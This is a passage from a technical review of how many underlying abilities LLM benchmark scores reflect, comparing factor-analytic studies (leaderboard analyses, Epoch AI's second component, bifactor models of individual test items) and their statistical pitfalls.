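A residual correlation between two tests acts like a small specific factor shared only by those two. The final model is therefore closer to a general factor with four specific factors than to a general factor with one. The researchers chose this structure after seeing the data, adding the third pair based on the fit statistics. They got very similar results in two larger samples, but those samples overlapped with the first. A good fit reached this way is weak evidence for these particular specific factors.

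The paper reports an omega hierarchical of 0.94, which looks too high for an equally weighted total of the 12 standardised scores. The squared general loadings add up to 7.87, so the general factor can contribute at most 12 × 7.87, or 94.4, to the variance of the total. That variance, calculated from the correlation table, is 108.1, so omega hierarchical can be at most 0.87, which would still be high.

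### One factor on recent leaderboards

Later studies with newer models and harder benchmarks have mostly found a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* applied factor analysis to scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and all ten benchmarks had high loadings on it, from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond (a subset of GPQA) to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines.

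Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used the same company's July 2026 leaderboard to test whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or long tasks with software tools, measure anything that academic benchmarks don't. Four of the leaderboard's twelve suitable benchmarks were economic. The analysis covered 96 configurations with complete scores, each an AI model at one reasoning setting. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, only one factor met the standard rules for retention, and the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

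Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, first with one factor and then with three. Using three factors reduced the squared prediction error by a modest 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. The gain appeared with the linear methods that predicted best but reversed with methods based on decision trees. Three factors also predicted the eight non-economic benchmarks better, so the extra information isn't specific to economic tasks. The scores seem to contain useful information beyond the first factor, even though the usual rules would discard it.

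### Epoch's second component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applies principal component analysis to scores from a wider range of benchmarks, the 39 that the Epoch Capabilities Index combines into one number. The first component accounted for only about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so it looks like general capability.

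The second component was borderline statistically significant. Its largest positive weights were on agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out long tasks such as office work or operating a computer. Its largest negative weights were on two visual benchmarks and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The component got its name because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

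This component could reflect a real difference in skills, since Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding. But it could appear even if agentic work isn't a single ability. If a developer works on several kinds of agentic task and neglects vision, its models' scores on those tasks will rise together. Epoch AI treats the component as weak evidence that general capability depends partly on what developers choose to work on.

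Epoch AI also publishes rank correlations between individual benchmarks, which it sorts into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. The methods note reverses the last two figures, but according to the main text, correlations are a little lower across categories. Specific factors for the categories would have to explain the gap of 0.11.

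A 2026 extension of the index replaces the single ability with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and an axis for older question-answering tests. It uses Bayesian item response theory and includes groups of humans as test-takers alongside the AI models. Humans do well on abstract puzzles and badly on graduate-level science, while many AI models do the reverse, so a single scale can't represent both rankings. The four-axis version predicts held-out scores much better than a single scale.

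However, the four axes depend heavily on assumptions. Only 6% of the table is filled in, and at first repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of axes. The runs agreed only after the developers assumed that expert humans are at least as good as less skilled ones on every axis, and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the humans and some older AI models differently on the agentic axis. The question-answering axis may also partly reflect the models' age, since the benchmarks that define it most clearly have no scores for models released after mid-2024.

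### Why the counts disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the rules for deciding how many factors to keep. Most of these rules use eigenvalues, which measure how much variance a component explains, in units of one test's variance. The Kaiser rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis keeps components whose eigenvalues are larger than those from random data with the same number of rows and columns.

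Both rules tend to miss specific factors when the general factor is strong. The nine-test example from the previous section has three real specific factors, but its first eigenvalue is 6.44 and the next two are 0.68, so the Kaiser rule and parallel analysis both keep only one component. A finding of "one factor" under these rules is therefore compatible with a bifactor structure. In Zhu's table, the first component accounts for 9.5 of the 12 units of variance, and a second would need to account for about 40% of the remaining variance to reach an eigenvalue of 1.

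The choice of rule can matter even when everything else stays the same. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) introduces a set of eight tests in Danish and applies the same factor analysis to it and four other tables of scores.

| Table of scores | AI models | Tests | Share of first factor | Factors by Kaiser rule | Factors by parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
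| Danoliterate (Danish) | 83 | 8 | 93% | 1 | 1 |
| ScandEval, Danish part | 199 | 8 | 88% | 1 | 2 |
| ScandEval, all languages | 199 | 24 | 77% | 2 | 2 |
| HELM Lite | 90 | 10 | 78% | 2 | 2 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 2,859 | 6 | 97% | 1 | 2 |

The rules give different results on two of the five tables, including the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has the strongest first factor. The percentages also need careful interpretation. On the Danish tests, the first factor's share is 93%, but the first principal component of the same scores accounts for 75% of the total variance, probably because the 93% is a share of only the variance that the tests have in common.

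The number of AI models also affects parallel analysis. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), a set of creativity tests, with 83 models and six domains, a first component needed an eigenvalue above 1.53 to beat random data. With the 2,859 models of the Open LLM Leaderboard and the same number of tests, the threshold would be only about 1.09, so much weaker factors can pass when there are many models. Kearns ran a parallel analysis on scores from the leaderboard's later version and kept five factors.

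Parallel analysis assumes that every row is independent. When a table contains thousands of near-duplicate models, its threshold for accepting a factor is too low, and chance patterns among a few base models can pass as factors. Families with many copies also get more weight in every correlation. Ilić and Gignac's filter removed models that had similar names and the same number of parameters, but a lightly modified copy with an unrelated name could still get through. Their results barely changed between 591 and 2,415 models, which suggests that the most obvious duplicates, at least, weren't responsible for the general factor. Zhu's 96 configurations raise the same concern, because one AI model can appear at several reasoning settings.

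### The choice of tests

A factor can appear only if several tests in the table depend on it. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because HELM included several text-prediction tasks, which the later studies left out. Epoch's second component similarly depends on having both agentic and visual benchmarks in the table.

A large first factor doesn't show that the tests are varied, either. In *AGC-Bench*, one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance across six domains of creativity, and for 76.8% after the researchers statistically removed fluid reasoning. That is more than Ilić and Gignac found across mathematics, reading and general knowledge.

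Less familiar tests can correlate weakly with standard benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also includes picture puzzles in which a model must work out the rule behind a grid of shapes. Scores on these puzzles had a correlation of 0.09 with the average score on eleven standard benchmarks. But only ten models took the test, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

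The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who rate test questions by the abilities they require, points out in a 2026 essay that the choice of AI models matters in a similar way. If every model in the sample has an ability, or none does, that ability produces no differences in scores and so no factor. A factor count therefore describes how a particular group of models differs on particular tests, not how many abilities any one model has. The team attributes the conflicting counts to changing populations of models and narrow test sets, and argues for defining a list of abilities in advance instead. Such a list doesn't depend on the sample, but someone has to decide which abilities to include.

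### Missing scores

Few models have scores on every benchmark. Zhu dropped every configuration that was missing a score, which reduced the sample from 421 to 96. Artificial Analysis had run the newest benchmarks only on those 96, so the results may not hold for the other configurations.

Epoch AI instead filled in each missing score with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. This keeps more models in the table, but the filled-in values are not independent evidence. If the models most similar to one version of Claude are other versions of Claude, the filled-in scores will make the family look more alike than the measured scores do. That could strengthen a component that separates Claude from other models. Researchers should check a component of borderline significance on complete data before relying on it.

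A third option is to calculate each correlation from the models that have both scores. Epoch AI does this and requires at least five shared models. With only five, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.98, so the median correlation across all benchmark pairs is more trustworthy than the correlation for any one pair with few shared models.

### Samples that span years

A wide range of release dates probably inflates the general factor the most, because a sample with both old and new models tends to include both weak and strong ones.

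Suppose that release date accounts for half of the variance in scores on each of two tests, and that the tests correlate at 0.5 among models released at the same time. In the full sample they'll correlate at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. Even if the tests were uncorrelated among models of the same age, they'd correlate at 0.5 in the full sample.

In Epoch AI's benchmark collection, METR's Time Horizons covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

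Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variance in the first factor (R² = 0.505). When he removed the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the three-factor analysis, this general factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but it was still by far the largest factor. Zhu notes that later models really are more capable, so the date trend isn't noise. The adjustment shows how much the benchmarks have in common beyond the fact that newer models do better on all of them.

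In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to avoid the problem by splitting models into periods. Across 19 models from different years, the first principal component of five benchmarks accounted for 90% of the variance. In separate analyses of each period using four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% for those from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer interprets the fall as a sign that models have become more specialised since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

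The idea is plausible, but the later period contains only four models. If four models had random scores on four tests, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average, so 64% is hardly different from chance. Krakauer acknowledges that the samples are too small for firm conclusions. In Zhu's much larger table from July 2026, the first component explains 79.4% of the variance, and there is no sign that the general factor has collapsed.

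### Specific ability or error?

When each model has only one score per benchmark, no analysis of those scores can separate a benchmark's own specific factor from error, because the two always appear together. This would be true even with thousands of unrelated models and no missing scores.

Humanity's Last Exam had a general loading of 0.77 in the ten-benchmark analysis, so the general factor accounts for 59% of the variance in its scores. The other 41% could come from knowledge that only this exam tests, the answer format, or luck with particular questions. A developer could deliberately improve a model's knowledge, whereas luck would average out over a longer test.

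If Epoch's median correlations came from a bifactor model with equal loadings, the general factor would account for 68% of the variance in each benchmark and the category's specific factor for 11%. The remaining 21% would be a mixture of benchmark-specific ability and error, which grouping benchmarks into categories does not separate. A category also needs at least three benchmarks, because two provide only one correlation, which determines the product of their specific loadings but not each loading.

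Answers to individual questions make it possible to separate a benchmark's specific factor from error. In the item-level models that Hardy and colleagues fit, the benchmark's factor influences all its items, while each item has its own error. If AI models that do unexpectedly well on some of a benchmark's items also do unexpectedly well on the others, the benchmark has a specific factor. If they don't, the leftover variance is error.

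Ilić and Gignac's data show how much even a little information about individual questions can help separate test-specific ability from error. Their mathematical knowledge test loaded 0.96 on the general factor, g, so g accounts for 92% of its variance. They used the individual questions to estimate the test's reliability, the share of variance that isn't error, at 0.93, which leaves only about 1% of the variance for any ability specific to the test.

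## Comparing factor structures on individual test questions

With answers to individual questions, analysts can compare correlations between questions from the same benchmark with correlations between questions from different benchmarks. Suppose every question has a loading of 0.6 on the general factor, g, and 0.4 on its benchmark's specific factor. Two questions from different benchmarks then correlate at 0.36, and two from the same benchmark at 0.52. The difference of 0.16 is the share of a question's variance due to the specific factor. g accounts for 0.36, and the remaining 0.48 is error.

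### A common factor in metabench

In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) looked for a common factor in model results on individual questions from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used six older benchmarks: ARC (school science), GSM8K (mathematical word problems), HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA (whether a model repeats common misconceptions) and Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to).

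They mainly wanted to shorten the tests. They started with 28,632 items and 6,875 AI models, of which 5,055 had taken all six benchmarks. They dropped items that nearly every model got right or that had almost no correlation with the total score, cut each benchmark to 350 items, and then kept the 858 most informative items overall. They fitted an item response model with a single ability to each benchmark. A factor analysis of the six ability estimates gave one common factor, which had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the total score.

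This is weaker evidence for a single general factor than it looks, because the design allows only one ability per benchmark, and dropping items unrelated to the total score may remove those most likely to reveal another. Kipnis and colleagues assumed one ability per benchmark because statistical models with more dimensions need many more test-takers per item. But the final factor analysis still used only one score per AI model per benchmark, as in the whole-benchmark studies, though the scores were cleaner.

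*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) reported three factors from an exploratory analysis of the same 858 items and 5,055 AI models. GSM8K questions are prominent in the first, HellaSwag and Winogrande dominate the second, and TruthfulQA has the highest loadings on the third. HellaSwag and Winogrande also correlated at 0.95 in Ilić and Gignac's data, so the two probably don't measure separate abilities.

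The two results are compatible because the later analysis used varimax, a rotation that favours factors with a few large loadings and many small ones. Varimax therefore tends to split a general factor among the others. Neither study compared competing factor structures on individual questions.

### Six structures and 400 samples of questions

Hardy and colleagues compared factor structures on individual test questions, using 4,287 submissions to the leaderboard's later version up to 13 March 2025. The data contain about 88 million answers to 20,743 questions from MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BBH, MATH, IFEval and MuSR.

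Fitting a factor model to all the items at once would take too much computing power and could overfit the quirks of particular questions. The study instead drew a small random set of items from every benchmark, fitted all the structures to it, and repeated this 400 times. A conclusion that depended on a few unusual questions would fail in most of the samples.

Five of the six structures were described earlier, and here each benchmark is a domain. The sixth is a correlated bifactor model, in which the specific factors may correlate with one another but not with g.

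They used two estimation methods. The first, diagonally weighted least squares, starts from tetrachoric correlations, which estimate the correlation between the continuous responses assumed to underlie two right-or-wrong items. Suppose half of the AI models get the first item right, half get the second right, and a third get both right. The plain correlation between the two items' 0/1 scores is 0.33, but the tetrachoric correlation is 0.50. Plain correlations also shrink when one item is much harder than the other, which can make easy and hard items look like tests of different abilities.

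The second method, called Metropolis–Hastings Robbins–Monro, uses each AI model's whole pattern of answers. It alternates between drawing plausible factor scores for every AI model and adjusting the loadings to fit those scores.

The table below gives medians across the samples. CFI compares each structure with a baseline in which no items correlate, so a value of 0.80 means the structure removes about 80% of the baseline's misfit. SRMR is roughly the typical gap between observed and predicted correlations.

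The last two columns measure how well each structure predicts held-out answers. AUC is the chance that a structure assigns a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. MAE is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual result, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | SRMR | AUC | MAE |
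|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| One factor | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Higher-order | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

Hardy and colleagues also report averages from a regression across the samples. These differ somewhat; the bifactor model's CFI, for example, is 0.84.

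### What the fit supports

The bifactor model fitted significantly better than all four simpler structures in every sample, but each sample included about 3,000 AI models, enough to make very small differences significant. The correlated bifactor model also fitted better than the ordinary bifactor model in every sample.

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) found a statistically clear but very small advantage for modeling two abilities instead of one. On about 704,000 held-out answers, the two-ability model predicted better, with a z-score of 8.2, even though the two abilities correlated at 0.965. On average, it assigned the actual result a probability about 0.03% higher in relative terms.

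The sizes of the differences in the table are more useful. The model with independent factors fits very badly because it predicts no correlation between benchmarks, so the usual practice of reporting each benchmark as a separate ability clearly misrepresents how scores relate.

The higher-order model fits almost as well as the correlated-factor model, with a CFI of 0.803 against 0.804 in the regression. The correlated-factor model estimates all 15 correlations between the six benchmark factors, while the higher-order model derives them from only six loadings on g. The similar fit is good evidence that one general factor can explain how the benchmarks correlate.

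The method doesn't produce such a factor from every set of items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 AI models' answers to 5,055 items from safety benchmarks. Two tests of refusing harmful requests loaded on the first factor at 0.92 and 0.90, while a test that penalises refusing harmless ones loaded at −0.64. This factor reflects how readily a model refuses, not how safe it is in general.

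The bifactor model's advantage over the higher-order model is smaller, at 0.04 on the CFI. It comes from dropping the proportionality constraint, so items within a benchmark probably differ in their ratio of general to specific loadings. Analysts need such differences to separate g from the specific factors. But Murray and Johnson's simulations showed that unmodelled links between items can produce the same advantage.

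### Predicting held-out answers

The bifactor model also predicted held-out answers best, though by a small margin. In the regression its AUC was 0.905, compared with 0.900 for independent factors, with standard errors of about 0.01. The bifactor model still usually ranked first within a sample, but its lead makes little practical difference.

Independent factors predict well because each one is estimated from other items in the same benchmark, and those items reflect both g and the specific ability. Someone who knows how an AI model did on half of the MATH items doesn't need its BBH answers to predict the other half. This kind of held-out prediction is therefore a weak test of whether a general factor exists. It provides better evidence for specific factors, because adding them to a single general factor raises the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91.

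The correlated bifactor model fits best, but its AUC is only 0.58. Hardy and colleagues use it as a check on flexibility and prefer the ordinary bifactor model, partly because flexible structures can fit chance patterns.

Overfitting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The correlated-factor model has an even lower AUC, 0.55, while the higher-order model reaches 0.89. These two structures imply almost the same correlations. The correlated-factor model has only nine more parameters, which should not lower the AUC this much with data from about 3,000 AI models.

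The MAE figures support the same conclusion. Both structures with correlated factors have median errors as low as those of the other structures. Predicting that every answer is wrong would give an MAE of about 0.35, since the AI models got 35% of items right when each benchmark counts equally. A median of 0.24 therefore requires useful predictions, which is hard to reconcile with a median AUC of 0.58.

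In the regression, the correlated bifactor model's AUC rises to 0.72, but its MAE worsens to 0.36. Such a large gap between medians and averages suggests that some runs predicted well and others failed, perhaps because one estimation method had trouble calculating scores for correlated factors. The evidence that correlated specific factors predict worse is therefore weak, and they may well describe these benchmarks better than uncorrelated ones.

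### A CFI below the usual standard

The bifactor model's CFI of 0.80 to 0.84 is well below the usual minimum of 0.95, and its SRMR of 0.11 to 0.12 is above the usual maximum of 0.08. Only its RMSEA of 0.05 is within the usual limit.

Hardy and colleagues argue against fixed cut-offs for fit indices such as the RMSEA. Those cut-offs come from simulations with 200 to 500 test-takers and fewer than 30 variables, whereas their own study has about 4,000 AI models and at least 30 items per sample. They argue that at this scale, small errors in the factor structure can inflate the RMSEA without affecting the main conclusions. They rely instead on agreement among several checks, including held-out prediction and refits with shuffled items.

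The objection to fixed cut-offs is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the high SRMR, because a larger sample makes the SRMR more accurate without raising it. A typical gap of 0.12 is also the same size as the residual correlation that a single factor left within each domain in the nine-test example, which had three real specific factors.

Some of the gap is probably noise, because tetrachoric correlations are imprecise for items that very few AI models get right, and MATH has many such items. But allowing the specific factors to correlate lowers the SRMR from 0.12 to 0.10 with only 15 more parameters, which would be unlikely if the gap were all noise. The bifactor model is the best of the simpler models, but it still misses a good deal of how the items relate.

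### Which specific factors can be measured

A specific factor may exist and still be hard to measure. Hardy and colleagues estimated the reliability of every factor's scores on test data. In the bifactor model, the general factor (g) had a median reliability of 0.85. In the table below, the independent-factor column shows how well the sampled items measure each benchmark's ability as a whole, and the bifactor column shows how well they measure what remains of that ability after accounting for g.

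| Benchmark | Items | Average score | Reliability, independent factors | Reliability, bifactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 531 | 42% | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| MATH (hardest level) | 686 | 12% | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| MMLU-Pro | 11,864 | 34% | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| BBH | 5,758 | 49% | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| GPQA | 1,192 | 30% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| MuSR | 712 | 43% | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The specific factors for MMLU-Pro, BBH, GPQA and MuSR all have reliabilities below 0.30, but for different reasons. MMLU-Pro and BBH scores are fairly reliable before the analysis removes g, so most of what they measure seems to be general. GPQA and MuSR scores are unreliable even with g included. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%, and the AI models averaged only 30%. A small sample of such questions measures any ability poorly, whether general or specific.

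IFEval and MATH keep most of their reliability. An AI model can be clearly better or worse at following instructions or solving competition problems than its g would predict, and a few items are enough to detect the difference.

With a reliability of 0.25, estimated scores correlate with the true scores at only 0.5, so a ranking of AI models on BBH-specific ability based on one of these samples would put many of them in the wrong order.

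The full benchmarks are much longer than the samples, though. Ten times as many similar items would raise a reliability of 0.25 to about 0.77 under the standard formula for lengthening a test. The gain would probably be smaller, because more items of the same kind don't remove the ambiguity between g and the specific factors. GPQA also has fewer distinct questions than its item count suggests. The count of 1,192 matches the sum of its three overlapping versions (198, 448 and 546 questions), so many questions appear two or three times.

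### Ranking models on g

Hardy and colleagues also ranked the AI models on g instead of the leaderboard average. The two rankings were broadly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.86. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top 10% stayed in the top 10% when ranked on g, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Of the models in the bottom 1%, 64% stayed there.

The top 1% contains about 43 models. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.86 would leave about 20 of them in the top 1%, but only one remained.

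A leaderboard average can rise without any change in g. IFEval counts for a sixth of the average, so a developer who trains a model specifically to follow formatting instructions can move it up the ranking. The models at the very top are likely to have high specific factors and some luck as well as a high g. Hardy and colleagues conclude that the top positions are very sensitive to noise in the leaderboard.

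But the way g was estimated may account for some of the change in ranking. The bifactor model also used each AI model's size, type of tuning and contributor. When the answers leave g uncertain, this moves the estimate towards what is typical for similar submissions, so a mid-sized model with an exceptional score tends to drop. Averaging over many samples of questions doesn't remove this effect, because it is in the same direction every time. Scores at the top are also close together, so small adjustments can change many ranks. Ranking the models on g from a bifactor model that leaves out size, tuning and contributor would show how much of the change comes from the adjustment.

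### Near-duplicate models

The 4,287 submissions came from 714 accounts and belonged to 54 model families. Many were fine-tunes (further-trained copies) or merges (combinations of several models' weights).

Models from the same family often give the same answers. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) compared fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, and found a correlation of 0.90 between their answers across all questions. Some of this similarity arises because any two models tend to fail on the hardest questions.

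If the 54 families were equal in size and two models from the same family correlated at only 0.5 on g, the 4,287 submissions would estimate the average g about as precisely as 107 unrelated models would.

Kipnis and colleagues partly addressed this problem by excluding merged models and those the leaderboard had flagged, but fine-tunes remained. Hardy and colleagues allowed for differences between contributors in their later regressions, but their comparison of the six structures treated every submission as independent. Drawing 400 sets of questions doesn't help, because the same AI models answered all of them. The result is stable across questions, but nobody knows whether it would hold for a different set of model families.

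One check would be to estimate the loadings on some families of AI systems and test them on others. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* partly does this by testing its models on AI systems left out of the estimation, although the estimation sample could still include relatives of those systems.

### From open models to the frontier

Developers chose which models to submit to the leaderboard, and Hardy and colleagues caution that the submissions don't represent language models in general. The sample also ends in March 2025, so it contains none of today's strongest systems.

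The general factor is the result most likely to hold for newer models and harder tests. Epoch AI's analysis includes both, and its weights on the first component are all positive, ranging from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond. The general factor may well explain less of the variance among frontier models alone, because they differ less in overall strength.

The specific factors are less likely to carry over to frontier models. The leaderboard includes raw pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, alongside models trained to follow instructions. Much of the IFEval factor could reflect that difference. Frontier developers train all their main products to follow instructions, so among those products the factor could be much weaker or reflect something else, such as how well a model handles long lists of requirements.

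Items also become less useful as AI models improve. An item that every model answers correctly can't correlate with anything, so harder benchmarks have to replace the old ones, and analysts have to re-estimate the loadings.

There are so far too few frontier models to compare factor structures on individual questions. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) used answers from 29 AI models to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers wanted to test whether the exam's eight subject areas corresponded to different abilities, but they couldn't run a confirmatory factor analysis. With so few models, the estimated correlations were inconsistent with one another, and no real set of 428 variables could have produced them all. Sampling fewer questions could avoid that problem, but a bifactor model with just 30 items already has 60 loadings to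 estimate from 29 models.

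## What stays correlated after the general factor is removed

The bifactor model's predicted correlations between the leaderboard's questions were typically off by about 0.12. Some of that error is noise, and the rest comes from pairs of questions that AI models tend to get right or wrong together for reasons that neither the general factor (g) nor the specific factors capture.

Such pairs violate local independence, the assumption that items are uncorrelated once the factors are held fixed. Suppose that among AI models with the same standing on every factor, half get one item right and half get a second item right. A quarter get both right if the items are locally independent, but half get both right if the second item is a copy of the first.

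Duplicate items make a test look more precise than it is. Suppose every item in a ten-item test has a loading of 0.6 on one ability, but five of the items are copies of the other five. Coefficient alpha, the usual estimate of reliability, would be 0.88, but the ability would account for only 74% of the variance in the total score, the same as with the five distinct items alone. *Item Selection Methods for Computer Adaptive Testing With Passages* credits the psychometrician Wendy Yen with pointing out this problem and a related one, biased estimates of discrimination. Items that share something besides the ability can seem to measure it better than they do, because the estimated factor shifts towards whatever they share.

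In human tests, some violations come from the test session. *Modeling Sequential Dependencies in Progressive Matrices* mentions people who run out of time before the last items and people who learn from earlier ones. Neither should matter much for AI models, because evaluators normally ask each question separately and nothing carries over. Violations in AI results must therefore come from the questions, the scoring, the models' abilities, or the choice of models in the table.

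### A hidden trait behind two items

Hardy and colleagues give the example of an unmodelled tendency to follow the required answer format. Suppose this trait has a variance of 1 across AI models and a loading of 0.5 on each of two items. It then adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 to their covariance. If both items also have a loading of 0.6 on g and a total variance of 1, their correlation is 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, compared with 0.36 from g alone. If the trait helped on one item and hurt equally on the other, the correlation would be 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11.

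The trait leaves a residual correlation only if the factors can't absorb it. It would become part of the estimated g if it affected every item in every benchmark, and part of a benchmark's specific factor if it affected all the items in only that benchmark. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that bifactor models are known to absorb local dependence in human data, and that nobody has studied whether the same happens with language models. Uncorrelated residuals therefore wouldn't prove that the factors are free of artefacts.

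### Finding the pairs

The standard tool for locating such pairs is the modification index. It works as follows.

1. The analyst fits the factor model with every residual covariance fixed at zero.
2. For one pair of items, the analyst calculates how steeply the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, would change if that pair's residual covariance moved slightly away from zero. A slope near zero means that the restriction costs almost nothing.
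3. The analyst squares the slope and divides it by the information, which measures how precisely the data determine this covariance when the other parameters are free to adjust. The result is the modification index, roughly the amount by which the model's misfit would fall if the two items could correlate freely. If the true residual covariance is zero, the index exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.
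4. Dividing the original slope by the same information gives the expected parameter change, which estimates the size and sign of the missing covariance.

For the two items above, the expected change should be about 0.25. Each item has a residual variance of 0.64, so the correlation between their residuals is 0.25 / 0.64, or 0.39. A positive value means that the correlation between two items is higher than the model predicts, and a negative value means that it is lower.

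The size of the expected change matters more than its statistical significance. In the simplest case, the index is the number of AI models times the squared correlation between the residuals. A trivial correlation of 0.04 gives a significant index of 4.8 with 3,000 AI models, but a nonsignificant 0.3 with 200. Testing many pairs also produces false positives, since thirty items form 435 pairs and about 22 would pass the 5% threshold by chance. Hardy and colleagues therefore average the expected changes over their 400 samples of questions, which shows stable patterns between benchmarks but does not single out individual questions.

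Neither statistic can establish a cause. A high index means the restriction is wrong, but as Hardy and colleagues stress, it doesn't mean the two questions are redundant. They might share a topic, a format or a grading error. Often more than one change would repair the model. For example, a negative expected change could go away if one item had an extra loading on another factor, or if someone corrected an item scored the wrong way round. To choose between explanations, researchers have to read the questions or change something and test again.

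### Links between benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues found that all six structures understated the links between items from different benchmarks. This is surprising for the one-factor model, which overstated the correlations across domains in the nine-test example. The direction of the average error may depend partly on how the expected changes were combined. It is less certain than the finding that substantial misfit remained in every structure, including the one with correlated specific factors.

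The structures made the opposite error with MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, and IFEval, which tests instruction following. They predicted a stronger correlation between the two than the data show, and this was the largest such overestimate. An influence that raises scores on one benchmark and lowers them on the other would produce this error, as with the trait with strengths of 0.5 and −0.5. Hardy and colleagues suspect training practices, since some kinds of tuning seem to affect the two benchmarks in opposite directions.

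### Shuffling the benchmark labels

Hardy and colleagues tested how much the benchmark names matter by shuffling the items among benchmarks, keeping each group the same size, and refitting the structures.

| Structure | CFI, true labels | CFI, shuffled labels | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.344 | 0.113 | 0.231 |
| One factor | 0.760 | 0.760 | none (uses no labels) |
| Higher-order | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.025 |
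| Correlated factors | 0.804 | 0.779 | 0.025 |
| Bifactor | 0.843 | 0.797 | 0.046 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.886 | 0.869 | 0.017 |

The independent-factor model drops the most because it can account for correlations between items only through their benchmark labels. The size of the drop shows that items from the same benchmark correlate more strongly than items from different ones, but the labels add much less once a model includes g.

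The bifactor model improves on the one-factor model by 0.083 with the true labels and by 0.037 with shuffled labels, so nearly half of the apparent benefit of benchmark factors remains when the groups are meaningless. For the correlated bifactor model the share is 87%, which weakens the case that it fits better because benchmark abilities are actually linked.

Some of the surviving benefit may not be noise. If a sample has five items from each of six benchmarks, a random group of five contains, on average, between one and two pairs from the same benchmark. A specific factor can capture those pairs by giving the other items in the group loadings near zero. It can also capture real patterns that cut across benchmarks. A benchmark's name is therefore only a partial guide to which items belong together. The names are probably the best guide for IFEval and MATH, whose specific factors were much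 more reliable than the other four.

### Subjects within Humanity's Last Exam

Subject labels within a single benchmark can be even less informative. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* covers only 29 AI models, too few for a confirmatory factor analysis of the exam's eight subject areas. The paper instead fits a single ability, subtracts the correlations it implies from the observed ones, and compares the remaining correlations between questions from the same subject with those between questions from different subjects.

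The average residual was −0.462 within subjects and −0.466 between them. Both are negative because the implied correlations apply to continuous abilities, while plain correlations between right-or-wrong answers are smaller. Comparing the two is still informative, and the difference is tiny, with a Cohen's d (the difference in standard deviations) of 0.016. In simulated data with only one ability, d averaged 0.006 and exceeded 0.047 5% of the time.

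With so few AI models, these tests could easily miss a real difference, so the researchers also simulated data with two or three abilities, each covering several subjects. When those abilities correlated at 0.8, the residual comparison detected them in 55% to 72% of the simulated datasets, depending on the number of abilities. A related test, which checks whether questions from the same subject cluster together, detected them in 79%. Like the residual comparison, it found no separate abilities in the real data. Separate subject abilities that correlate at 0.8 or less are therefore unlikely. When the simulated abilities correlated at 0.9, each test detected them in at most 37% of the datasets, so weaker differences between subjects remain possible.

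Another result in the same study, however, suggests more than one ability. The researchers ranked the AI models by accuracy in each subject and compared the rankings. The median correlation between two subjects was 0.43. A single ability would give about 0.68, and only 0.6% of the single-ability simulations produced a value that low. Abilities that correlate at 0.5 to 0.6 would typically produce a median of 0.43, but the clustering test should almost always have detected abilities that distinct.

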